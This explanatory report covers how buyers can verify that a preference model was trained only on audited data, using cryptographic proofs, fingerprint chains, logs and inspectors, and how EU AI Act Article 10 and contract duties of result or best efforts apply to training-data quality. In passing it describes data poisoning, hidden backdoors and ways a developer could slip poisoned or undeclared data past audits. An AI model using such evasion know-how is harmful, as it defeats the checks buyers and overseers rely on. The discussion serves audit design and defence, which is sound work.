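A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of a chip or a committee. In the design by Akgül and colleagues, the developer first commits to the data, the starting model and the settings. For every update, it proves that the batch came from the committed data, that the gradients were computed from the batch, and that the new weights were computed from the gradients. It then folds these proofs into one that takes under a fifth of a second to check. The design can also enforce a quota for each category in each pass over the data, which would catch the medical pairs used ten times.

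Producing the proofs is the hard part. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each update for an image network with 10 million parameters. One pass through the 50,000 pairs in batches of 64 requires 782 updates, so the proofs would take about eight days for a network hundreds of times smaller than a typical preference model. Akgül and colleagues train only a small add-on to the model and report 17 to 31 seconds per update, so 782 updates would take four to seven hours. Proving time depends on the base model and the length of the texts, so a buyer would have to measure it on their own model. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still judged that verifiable training lagged far behind what the most advanced models would require.

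The proofs use simplified arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models of Akgül and colleagues 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They also make the training procedure public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and many developers treat that procedure as a trade secret.

A newer kind of proof is much faster because it does not cover the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's scores on them. A buyer could use this to confirm that a secret model performs as promised, but a model trained on an undisclosed second file could pass just as easily.

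### Showing that no other data were used

A verifier can show that a model learned from a given pair with evidence about that pair alone. Showing that the model learned from nothing outside the audited data requires accounting for every change to the weights between a known starting model and the finished one. Memorisation tests can't do this, because they can only check for items the verifier has seen.

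In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) run a program alongside training that records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, with hashes of the batch and the optimizer's internal state. The fingerprint before each update must match the one after the previous update, so an undeclared update in between would cause a mismatch. The program also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change. By replaying that 1%, Liu and Sharma detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, when the amounts were comparable to those in published poisoning attacks.

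The attacks were spread evenly over the run, however. A developer who put 250 poisoned examples into just four updates would have about a 4% chance of being caught. The fast version of the system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is determined to cheat.

| Method | Model in the experiment | Cost | Can it rule out other data? |
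|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-running | Only large or widespread additions |
| Random replay, Su and colleagues | 4 billion, with 25 million trained | 14.3% more compute | Within the replayed intervals |
| Chain of fingerprints, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | With a probability that depends on how many updates it replays |
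| Proof of every update, Kaizen | 10 million | About 15 minutes per update | Yes |
| Proof of a test score, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | No |

A "yes" in the last column covers only training from the starting model onwards. Every later update could use only the declared data even if the base model had already been tuned on another company's preference data. The declared data can also carry the influence of undeclared data, for example when another model wrote the responses. A developer could also train 20 models on the audited file and keep the one that scores best on a private set of preference pairs. Each run would pass, even though the private set determined which model was kept. A contract can reduce this last problem by requiring the developer to register every run before it starts.

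### Why a preference model is easier to check

Showing that the audited data were used in training is far easier for a preference model than for pretraining, because the verifier can repeat the entire run. Suppose a preference model has 8 billion parameters and its training file has 50,000 pairs of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) each, counting the prompt with each response. The file then has 100 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A data-center GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over three hours. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as long, about 500,000 GPU-hours, and a verifier could repeat only a small fraction of it.

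Fine-tuning is also easier to verify with cryptographic proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls training small add-ons the natural starting point for such proofs, because the large base model stays fixed.

Rounding remains a problem even with a full replay. In tests by Su and colleagues, an older check that compared only the overall distance between weights let the attack on Qwen3-4B succeed on every target when the checkpoints were 2,000 updates apart. An inspector who replays the 782 updates should therefore compare results at short intervals. It would be simpler to skip the comparison and have the developer use the model from the inspector's own run.

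The advantage shrinks in the next stage, when the developer trains a language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. The language model generates new responses throughout this stage, so the training can be replayed only if the developer logs them all.

### Logs, retained copies and an inspector on site

Ordinary record-keeping can provide much of the same evidence with little overhead. China's standards already call for records of how developers collect and correct data, and a training log extends these records to each model update. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a log in which every entry lists the documents used in that step, some test results, a commitment to the new weights, and a hash that covers the previous entry. An auditor recomputes the data commitment, follows the chain of hashes, compares the first and last entries with the starting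 and finished models, and looks for inconsistencies.

Others can use such a log to detect later tampering, but not entries that were false when the developer wrote them. For the log to serve as a check on the developer, someone outside the company has to receive the hashes as training proceeds, and the developer has to keep the data, code and checkpoints so that others can replay any entry. This need not take much storage. In *SciCheck*, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints from one pass over the data with a single Merkle root, then keeps only the stretches of training sampled for checking.

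An on-site inspector can see things that a log can't show, such as a second machine or an open network connection. For rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a data center's operator send its full training records to another data center that both sides trust, which would re-run parts of the training. It also proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of their own memory, which it estimates is one to five years away. For a three-hour run on one GPU, the inspector can simply be in the room. This requires the developer to trust the inspector with its data and code, and everyone else to trust that the inspector won't take a bribe.

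### A minimal protocol for the purchase

For the preference model, the following steps need no new cryptography:

1. The developer publishes the Merkle root of the 50,000 pairs, with hashes of the base model, the training code and the settings, including any weights and repeats. It also publishes any rule for dropping pairs.
2. A public lottery produces a random number after that date. The number selects the audit sample and, combined with the root, fixes the order of the pairs in training.
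3. If the developer applies its rule for dropping pairs, the inspector applies the same rule to the sample and draws further pairs until the panel has again agreed on 308. Any other change to the file requires a new root and a new audit.
4. The inspector reads the training code, then runs it on a machine with no network connection that holds only the committed files. The machine logs the pairs used in each of the 782 updates and saves a checkpoint every 50 updates.
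5. The inspector records the hash of the finished weights. The developer may deploy only that model, and the inspector may compare the hash of the deployed file at any time without notice.
6. The developer keeps the files, log and checkpoints for as long as the model is in use, plus an agreed number of years. Any further training starts again at the first step.

If the developer will not let an inspector handle its weights, the two sides can carry out the fourth step on secure hardware in a neutral data center. The inspector then reads the training program but never sees the data or the model. The same steps work for the safety classifier and the demonstrations, whose files are smaller.

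## Choosing between a duty of best efforts and a duty of result

A vendor under a duty of result is in breach if its labels fall short of the promised standard, however careful the work was. Under a duty of best efforts, it is in breach only if it puts in less than the required effort. The EU's AI Act mixes both duties in one sentence about training data. In a contract, a duty of result works best when a test can show whether the labels meet the standard and the vendor controls the outcome.

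### Where the distinction comes from

In 1925, the French jurist René Demogue distinguished an *obligation de résultat*, or duty of result, from an *obligation de moyens*, or duty of means. The standard example of a duty of means comes from medicine. In 1936, in a case about a patient injured by X-ray treatment, France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care in line with current science, not a cure. A carrier has a duty of result because it promises that the parcel will arrive.

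The distinction matters mainly because it determines who has to prove what. A customer whose parcel is missing need only show that it did not arrive. The carrier is then liable unless it proves that the loss was caused by an outside event it could neither foresee nor avoid. A patient has to prove that the doctor was at fault, which is much harder. French courts also use an intermediate duty, under which professionals are liable unless they prove they were not at fault. France's 2016 contract law reform left the distinction out of the civil code, but courts still apply it.

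The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, include both duties in Article 5.1.4. A party with a duty of result must achieve the result, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make. In the official commentary's example, a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 is in breach. A distributor who promised only best efforts to expand sales would have to promote the product and visit customers, but could sell far fewer without breach.

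Contracts often don't specify which duty applies. Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding: the wording, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The last two are especially useful for training data, because promising perfect labels is very risky and the buyer influences the labels by writing the guideline.

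Under English law, a party who breaks a contractual promise generally cannot defend itself by saying it did its best, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Raineri v Miles* (1980). Parties who want a weaker duty have to write it into the contract, usually as "best endeavours" or "reasonable endeavours". In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), the Court of Appeal held that a land buyer's promise to use best endeavours to get planning permission included appealing against a refusal. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), best endeavours obliged an airport to stay open outside its normal hours even though it lost money by doing so. Reasonable endeavours is weaker. The judge in *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007) thought it probably required a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours required all of them.

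Under either phrase, the complaining party normally has to prove that the other did too little. Singapore's Court of Appeal, drawing on English cases, eased this burden in *KS Energy v BR Energy* (2014). Once the complaining party points to steps the other could have taken, the other ordinarily has to show that it took them, that they were not reasonably required, or that they would have failed.

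### How strict Article 10(3) is

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, required the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, this was a duty of result that allowed no errors. A file at the purchase's acceptable error rate of 2% would have contained about 700 errors, each of them a breach. Because an authority could have proved a breach with a single bad label, a company could have proved compliance only by checking every label perfectly.

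The Council and the Parliament both softened the wording. In December 2022 the Council inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete". In June 2023 the Parliament instead required the data to be "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. That would have made the rule on errors a rule about process, which an inspector could have checked largely from records. The final text follows the Council on errors but takes "sufficiently representative" from the Parliament. The current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete ...".

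The words "to the best extent possible" come after "relevant" and "sufficiently representative", so they most naturally apply only to errors and completeness. Effort does not excuse a failure to meet the other requirements. Suppose a company needs 50 older annotators and can find only 30 despite a long search. It can argue that 30 is sufficient for the system's purpose, but it cannot use the search as an excuse. The same applies to the next sentence of the paragraph, which requires "appropriate statistical properties". These duties are strict in form, but words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" do not set an exact threshold.

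It is less clear whether "in view of the intended purpose" applies to the whole list or only to completeness. The German version, which has equal legal force, puts the reference to purpose before all four requirements, which supports the broader reading. That reading also makes more sense, because nobody can judge whether data are relevant without knowing what they are for.

It is harder to say what "possible" means. On a strict reading, a company has to reach the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve. But more checking almost always removes more errors, so this reading doesn't establish when the company can stop. Three reviewers for every safety prompt in the purchase would cost $78,000, and a fourth would probably find errors the others missed. On a more lenient reading, the company has to do what a careful developer would do given the intended purpose. Courts will probably prefer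 something close to the lenient reading, since EU law generally requires burdens to be proportionate.

A change to Article 4 of the Act is a reason not to read the qualifier too leniently. That article used to require companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes obligations to ensure a sufficient level as stringent. It replaced the Article 4 obligation with a duty to support AI literacy, and added that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level". It also changed three other paragraphs of Article 10 but left paragraph 3 alone. The legislators therefore knew how to write a pure duty of effort and did not write one for data. This is modest evidence, because they may not have considered the point.

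By contrast, the Commission's own summary of Article 10 overstates the duty. According to the summary, companies' data must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors", with no qualifier. The page includes a warning that its summaries are not legally binding, but a buyer who copied that sentence into a contract would bring back the 2021 rule.

Recital 67, one of the explanatory notes that introduce the Act, applies the requirements to data sets "including the labels", according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*. A wrong label therefore counts as an error even if the text it describes is faultless. The Parliament had wanted the words about labels in Article 10 itself. The recital also says that the duty to have complete and error-free data should not affect privacy-preserving techniques, so removing names from prompts does not make the data incomplete in the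 relevant sense. Companies may use third parties that offer certified verification of data governance and data set integrity, as long as the data comply.

None of this sets a maximum error rate for an inspector to apply. To establish a breach of the error requirement, an authority would have to show how many labels are wrong, which sampling can estimate, and that fewer errors were possible, which sampling can't show. Article 10 also lets a company meet the requirements through a combination of data sets, which can change the measured error rate. If 5% of the 35,000 decidable pairs in the purchase are wrong, and the buyer adds 105,000 of its own with 1% wrong, the combined error rate is 2%. Article 10 doesn't say how an authority should treat a file with a high error rate when the combined rate is low.

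In practice, the company has to present its evidence first. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the authorities can demand access to the training data. They still have to justify a finding of infringement, but a company with no record of its checks would struggle to show that it had done its best.

### Which alignment data Article 10 covers

Article 10 applies to the data behind high-risk AI systems, and most alignment training sets have no connection to one. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness or evaluating students. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt because they pose no significant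 risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task.

| Data set | Does Article 10 apply? |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs for a general-purpose chatbot | No, unless the provider intends the chatbot for a high-risk use |
| Demonstrations that teach a model to rank job applicants | Yes |
| Preference pairs used to train that model directly | Yes |
| Preference pairs for a separate preference model that scores the ranking model's outputs during training | Probably |
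| Examples for a safety classifier built into the applicant-ranking system | Yes |
| Examples for a self-harm filter on a general-purpose chatbot | No |
| Examples for a classifier that serves as a safety component in a water network | Yes |
| Examples for a classifier that serves as a safety component in machinery | Not directly |

Article 10 probably covers the preference pairs used to train a separate preference model. This is uncertain because the Act defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's learnable parameters, and these pairs fit the parameters of a model that the company never ships. However, Article 10 requires a high-risk system to be "developed on the basis of" data sets that meet its criteria, and the pairs plainly shaped the system. It would also be odd if a company could avoid the rule by putting a preference model between the labels and the finished model.

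A safety component makes a system high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by Annex I or to critical infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot is neither, so the self-harm filter does not make it high-risk on this ground, even though the filter seems to have a safety function. Under the definition introduced in July 2026, a component has that function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, and the filter blocks encouragement of suicide.

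Machinery used to fall directly under Article 10, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to a part of Annex I where separate rules will apply. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and they should apply by August 2, 2028. The Commission can also limit how Article 10 applies to other products if their own safety laws already provide equal protection.

Alignment data outside Article 10 can still matter legally. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending Regulation lists data cleaning, refusal training and content classifiers as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The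 rule thus combines elements of a duty of best efforts and a duty of result, and compliance depends on the system's behavior rather than the number of wrong labels.

Article 10 binds the company that provides the high-risk system. Article 25(4) affects the data vendor because it requires a written agreement between that company and anyone who supplies services or components for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The list of supplies does not name labelled files, but annotation is a service, so the vendor would probably need such an agreement if the buyer were building a tool to rank job applicants. The July amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. If the buyer is building an ordinary chatbot, Article 10 does not apply and the vendor owes only what the contract and general law require.

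### What the Code of Practice requires for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for their providers in July 2025. The Code includes commitments to keep records about training data, but it sets no limit on wrong labels.

In the Code's documentation form, providers state where their data came from, how they obtained and selected the data, and roughly how many items there are. They also describe the methods and resources used to annotate data, the models used to generate synthetic data, and any measures to detect biases or unsuitable sources. The European Commission's AI Office can request these answers. They would help an inspector find out whether people or models labelled a set of preference pairs, but a provider could complete the form by accurately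 describing a careless annotation process.

The copyright chapter concerns lawful access to material and respect for owners' wishes. The safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one possible way to reduce serious risks, alongside training a model to refuse certain requests. Providers choose measures that suit the risk, which is closer to a duty of best efforts than a duty of result, although they must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

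Someone who fine-tunes another company's model doesn't usually take on these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the earlier calculation, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 preference pairs took about 1/150,000 of the compute needed to pretrain it.

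### When the rules apply and which standards count

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will now apply from:

- December 2, 2027, for systems with a use listed in Annex III;
- August 2, 2028, for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The Regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a system on a new preference file counts as a significant design change, so a company that retrains its model every few weeks should not assume that its system remains exempt.

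A company can make its position much safer by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to it also meets the legal requirements it covers. The citation in effect moves the burden of proof from the company to the authority, which can still rebut the presumption with evidence. The Commission therefore slightly overstated the protection when it said, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are automatically deemed compliant.

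By December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the citation to October 14, only nine months after the failed vote on the standard in January. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 21, 2026) describes the other requested standards as still under development. These include prEN 18284, the draft on data quality.

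EN 18286 mainly helps companies comply with Article 17, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes procedures for collecting and labelling data, so the standard supports a claim that a company has organised its work properly. It doesn't create a presumption that the resulting labels are right, because the European Commission, in its request for the standards, limits the presumption to requirements that a cited standard covers.

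Adoption by a European standards body is not enough for a presumption of conformity either. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), a Chinese news report from November 26, announced that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard on managing the quality of training data. The report calls the standard an important technical reference for compliance assessments in more than 30 countries, but doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal. Without that citation, a company can use the standard as evidence of good practice, but gets no presumption.

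On November 27, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written. By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It presents the Code of Practice as a comparable tool, but European Parliament researchers point out that the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

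A buyer signing now can't rely on a standard to define acceptable labels, so they have to write the duty into the contract.

### Three clauses for the same purchase

The buyer and vendor of the 50,000 preference pairs could write the promise about labels in three ways.

A zero-error clause might read:

Every label on a decidable pair in the delivered file is correct.

A best-efforts clause might read:

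The vendor makes the efforts that a careful professional supplier of preference data would make in the same circumstances to ensure that the labels on decidable pairs are correct. The vendor keeps a record of its training, checks and corrections, and gives the buyer a copy on request.

A test clause might read:

The delivered file passes the sampling test in Annex C, which allows at most 10 wrong labels among 308 decidable pairs. The vendor cannot excuse a failed test by showing that it took care. If the file fails, the buyer may refuse it and owes nothing for it. A pass is conclusive as to the error rate on decidable pairs, except for fraud.

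Suppose the inspector finds that 14 of the 308 labels, or 4.5%, are wrong. The buyer refuses to pay. The vendor answers that all 200 annotators passed an entrance test and that second reviewers rechecked 5% of the labels.

Under the zero-error clause, any one of the 14 labels the inspector found is enough for the buyer to win. A sample of 308 from a file with a 2% error rate contains at least one wrong label 99.8% of the time, so an acceptable vendor would nearly always be in breach. If one in 300 of the panel's unanimous verdicts is wrong, the inspector will report at least one error in even a perfect file 64% of the time. A buyer who regrets the purchase could use the clause to escape a fair bargain, and a vendor who understands it will either refuse to sign or charge for the risk. A court might also award very little for one wrong label, so the clause may be worth little to an honest buyer.

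Under the best-efforts clause, the 14 errors alone prove almost nothing, because even a careful vendor can sometimes make that many. The buyer asks for the records, which show that 30 annotators joined late and that second reviewers found clear errors in 68 of the 375 labels they rechecked from this group, compared with 43 of 2,125 from everyone else. Nobody retrained the 30 or relabelled their work. The buyer argues that any careful supplier would have done so. The vendor replies that it checked as many labels as its competitors do and that retraining would have meant missing the deadline.

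The buyer probably has the better argument, but the outcome depends on expert evidence and small differences in wording. If the contract said "best endeavours" under English law, the vendor would have to take every reasonable course, which seems to include retraining 30 people. If it said "reasonable endeavours", the vendor could argue that rechecking 5% of the labels was enough. If the vendor had kept no useful records, the buyer might have been unable to prove anything about the vendor's efforts, although failing to keep records would breach the second sentence of the clause.

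Under the test clause, the file fails because the sample contains 14 errors and the limit is 10. The records don't matter, and the vendor can only argue that the inspector broke the procedure. If it shows, for instance, that the reviewers used an outdated guideline, the inspector has to judge the sample again. A file with 2% errors would produce 14 or more errors in such a sample less than 0.5% of the time, and both sides accepted the risk of an unlucky sample when they signed.

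The buyer also accepted a risk, because a file with a true error rate of 4.5% passes this test about 18% of the time. If the sample had contained only 8 errors, the vendor would have received full payment despite ignoring the warning about its 30 annotators.

| | Zero errors | Best efforts | Named test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must prove | One wrong label | That a careful supplier would have done more | At least 11 errors in a valid sample |
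| The vendor's main defence | The panel was wrong | It took the steps expected of a careful supplier | The inspector broke the procedure |
| Result with 14 errors in the sample | Breach | Depends on the records | Breach |
| Result with 8 errors in the sample | Breach | Depends on the records | No breach |

For a file this size, the test clause is clearly the best of the three. The panel's work on the test costs about $1,700, whereas a dispute over professional standards, with an expert on each side, could easily cost more than the human labour on the pairs (about $65,000).

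### Which duty suits which requirement

The test clause suggests using duties of result for anything an inspector can measure or look up in a record, and duties of best efforts for everything else. This rule works for much of the purchase. The vendor can guarantee that every pair has an annotator code, that 1,000 safety prompts carry the label "harmful", and that a second person approved each safety label. It can't sensibly guarantee that the file covers every hazard that will matter next year, so it should promise a careful search for those hazards instead.

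Some measurable properties make poor duties of result because the vendor does not control them. A buyer can measure how often its trained model refuses harmful requests, but that rate depends on the base model and the training method as well as on the vendor's data. The share of undecidable pairs is also measurable, but a vague guideline from the buyer can push it up. Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles lists the other party's ability to influence performance as a factor in deciding which duty applies. If the buyer has a large influence, the vendor should promise a result only under conditions that remove that influence. For example, it could guarantee the refusal rate of a named model trained with a fixed program.

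A vendor should also make strict promises about some things that an inspector cannot measure, such as that no language model secretly wrote the labels. Tests on the file may not detect a violation, but the vendor knows or can find out whether one occurred, and it controls the outcome. If the vendor promised only best efforts, a buyer who learned from a former employee that a model wrote the labels would still have to argue about how carefully the vendor had supervised its staff. Under a strict promise, the employee's evidence would be enough. The buyer may never obtain such evidence, so the promise is hard to verify, but it gives the vendor a good reason to check its own staff.

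A hidden backdoor falls between these cases. The vendor controls who can add data, but a skilled attacker might deceive even a careful vendor. The French intermediate duty fits well here. If the buyer traces a backdoor to the file, the vendor should be liable unless it can prove that it followed the agreed access controls. The vendor holds the access logs, so it can prove this much more easily than the buyer can prove the opposite.

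A duty of result suits an outcome that the vendor controls and that someone could verify with a test, a count, a record or later evidence. A duty of best efforts suits an outcome that depends heavily on the buyer, third parties or future events.

### Whether suppliers will aim only at the test

A supplier who is paid for passing a test may neglect everything the test leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, strong rewards for the measured task draw effort away from the other. In some cases the employer does better to pay a fixed wage. On this argument, a strict test for label errors could make the data worse overall.

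The danger is smaller than with a fixed exam, because the inspector draws the pairs to check from the file after the vendor has delivered it. The vendor can't prepare 308 good pairs and neglect the others. To pass reliably, it has to label nearly all the decidable pairs correctly, which is what the buyer wanted.

A vendor may neglect properties that the contract doesn't test, such as the labels on undecidable pairs and the difficulty of the comparisons. The buyer can add tests, such as a minimum share of close comparisons, but each one costs money and gives an honest vendor another chance to fail by bad luck. Listing ten properties in the contract and testing three chosen by public lottery costs less. A vendor that neglects one of the ten then has a 30% chance of being tested on it, which is a strong deterrent if failure means losing the whole payment.

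A general duty of best efforts can cover what remains. It might, for example, forbid the vendor to choose pairs because they are easy to label. The contract must then specify how the two duties fit together, because courts may enforce both. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed foundations for an offshore wind farm with reasonable care and followed the required technical standard, but the standard contained a mistaken formula and the foundations began to fail. The UK Supreme Court held the contractor liable because it had promised a design life of 20 years elsewhere in the contract. A data vendor could likewise pass the sampling test and still be liable if it had promised "accurate labels throughout" in an annex. The test clause prevents this by making a pass conclusive on the error rate, while leaving other promises in place.

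### Whether records can prove best efforts

The other objection is that a duty of best efforts is easier to verify than it seems, because a vendor can record what it did. An inspector can confirm that 200 annotators passed an entrance test, that second reviewers checked 5% of the labels, and that someone investigated every annotator with an unusual number of corrections. The log in the dispute exposed 30 badly trained people, whom the sampling test would never have identified.

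This is a good argument for keeping records, but it changes the nature of the duty. Once the contract lists the steps, each one becomes a small duty of result. If the contract requires the vendor to recheck 5% of the labels and it doesn't, it has breached that duty, whatever its intentions. The best-efforts standard then applies only to whether the vendor took the steps carefully and whether they were enough.

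Records can give some evidence of care. A reviewer who approved 600 pairs in an hour spent an average of six seconds on each, which is too little time to read two long responses. But a reviewer who spends a minute on each pair may still not be paying attention, and a vendor can invent timestamps.

Judging whether the steps were enough is harder, because the industry has no agreed level of effort to compare them with. Published projects range from rechecking 15% of the data to having several people judge every item, and an expert witness could defend either as normal. A doctor's duty of care is easier to enforce because medicine has textbooks, professional bodies and a long line of court decisions.

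A cited European standard could eventually describe what a careful data provider does, and courts could then use it to judge effort even in contracts that don't mention it. Until then, a drafter who wants a best-efforts clause that an outsider can check should list the minimum steps, require a record of each, and state what the vendor must do when a record shows a problem. For the purchase, the clause could require the vendor to relabel all of an annotator's work if second reviewers recheck at least 50 of that annotator's labels and find clear errors in more than 10% of them. If each annotator produces 250 labels, a 5% recheck covers only about 12 of them, so the vendor would have to recheck more of the work of anyone who makes an early mistake.
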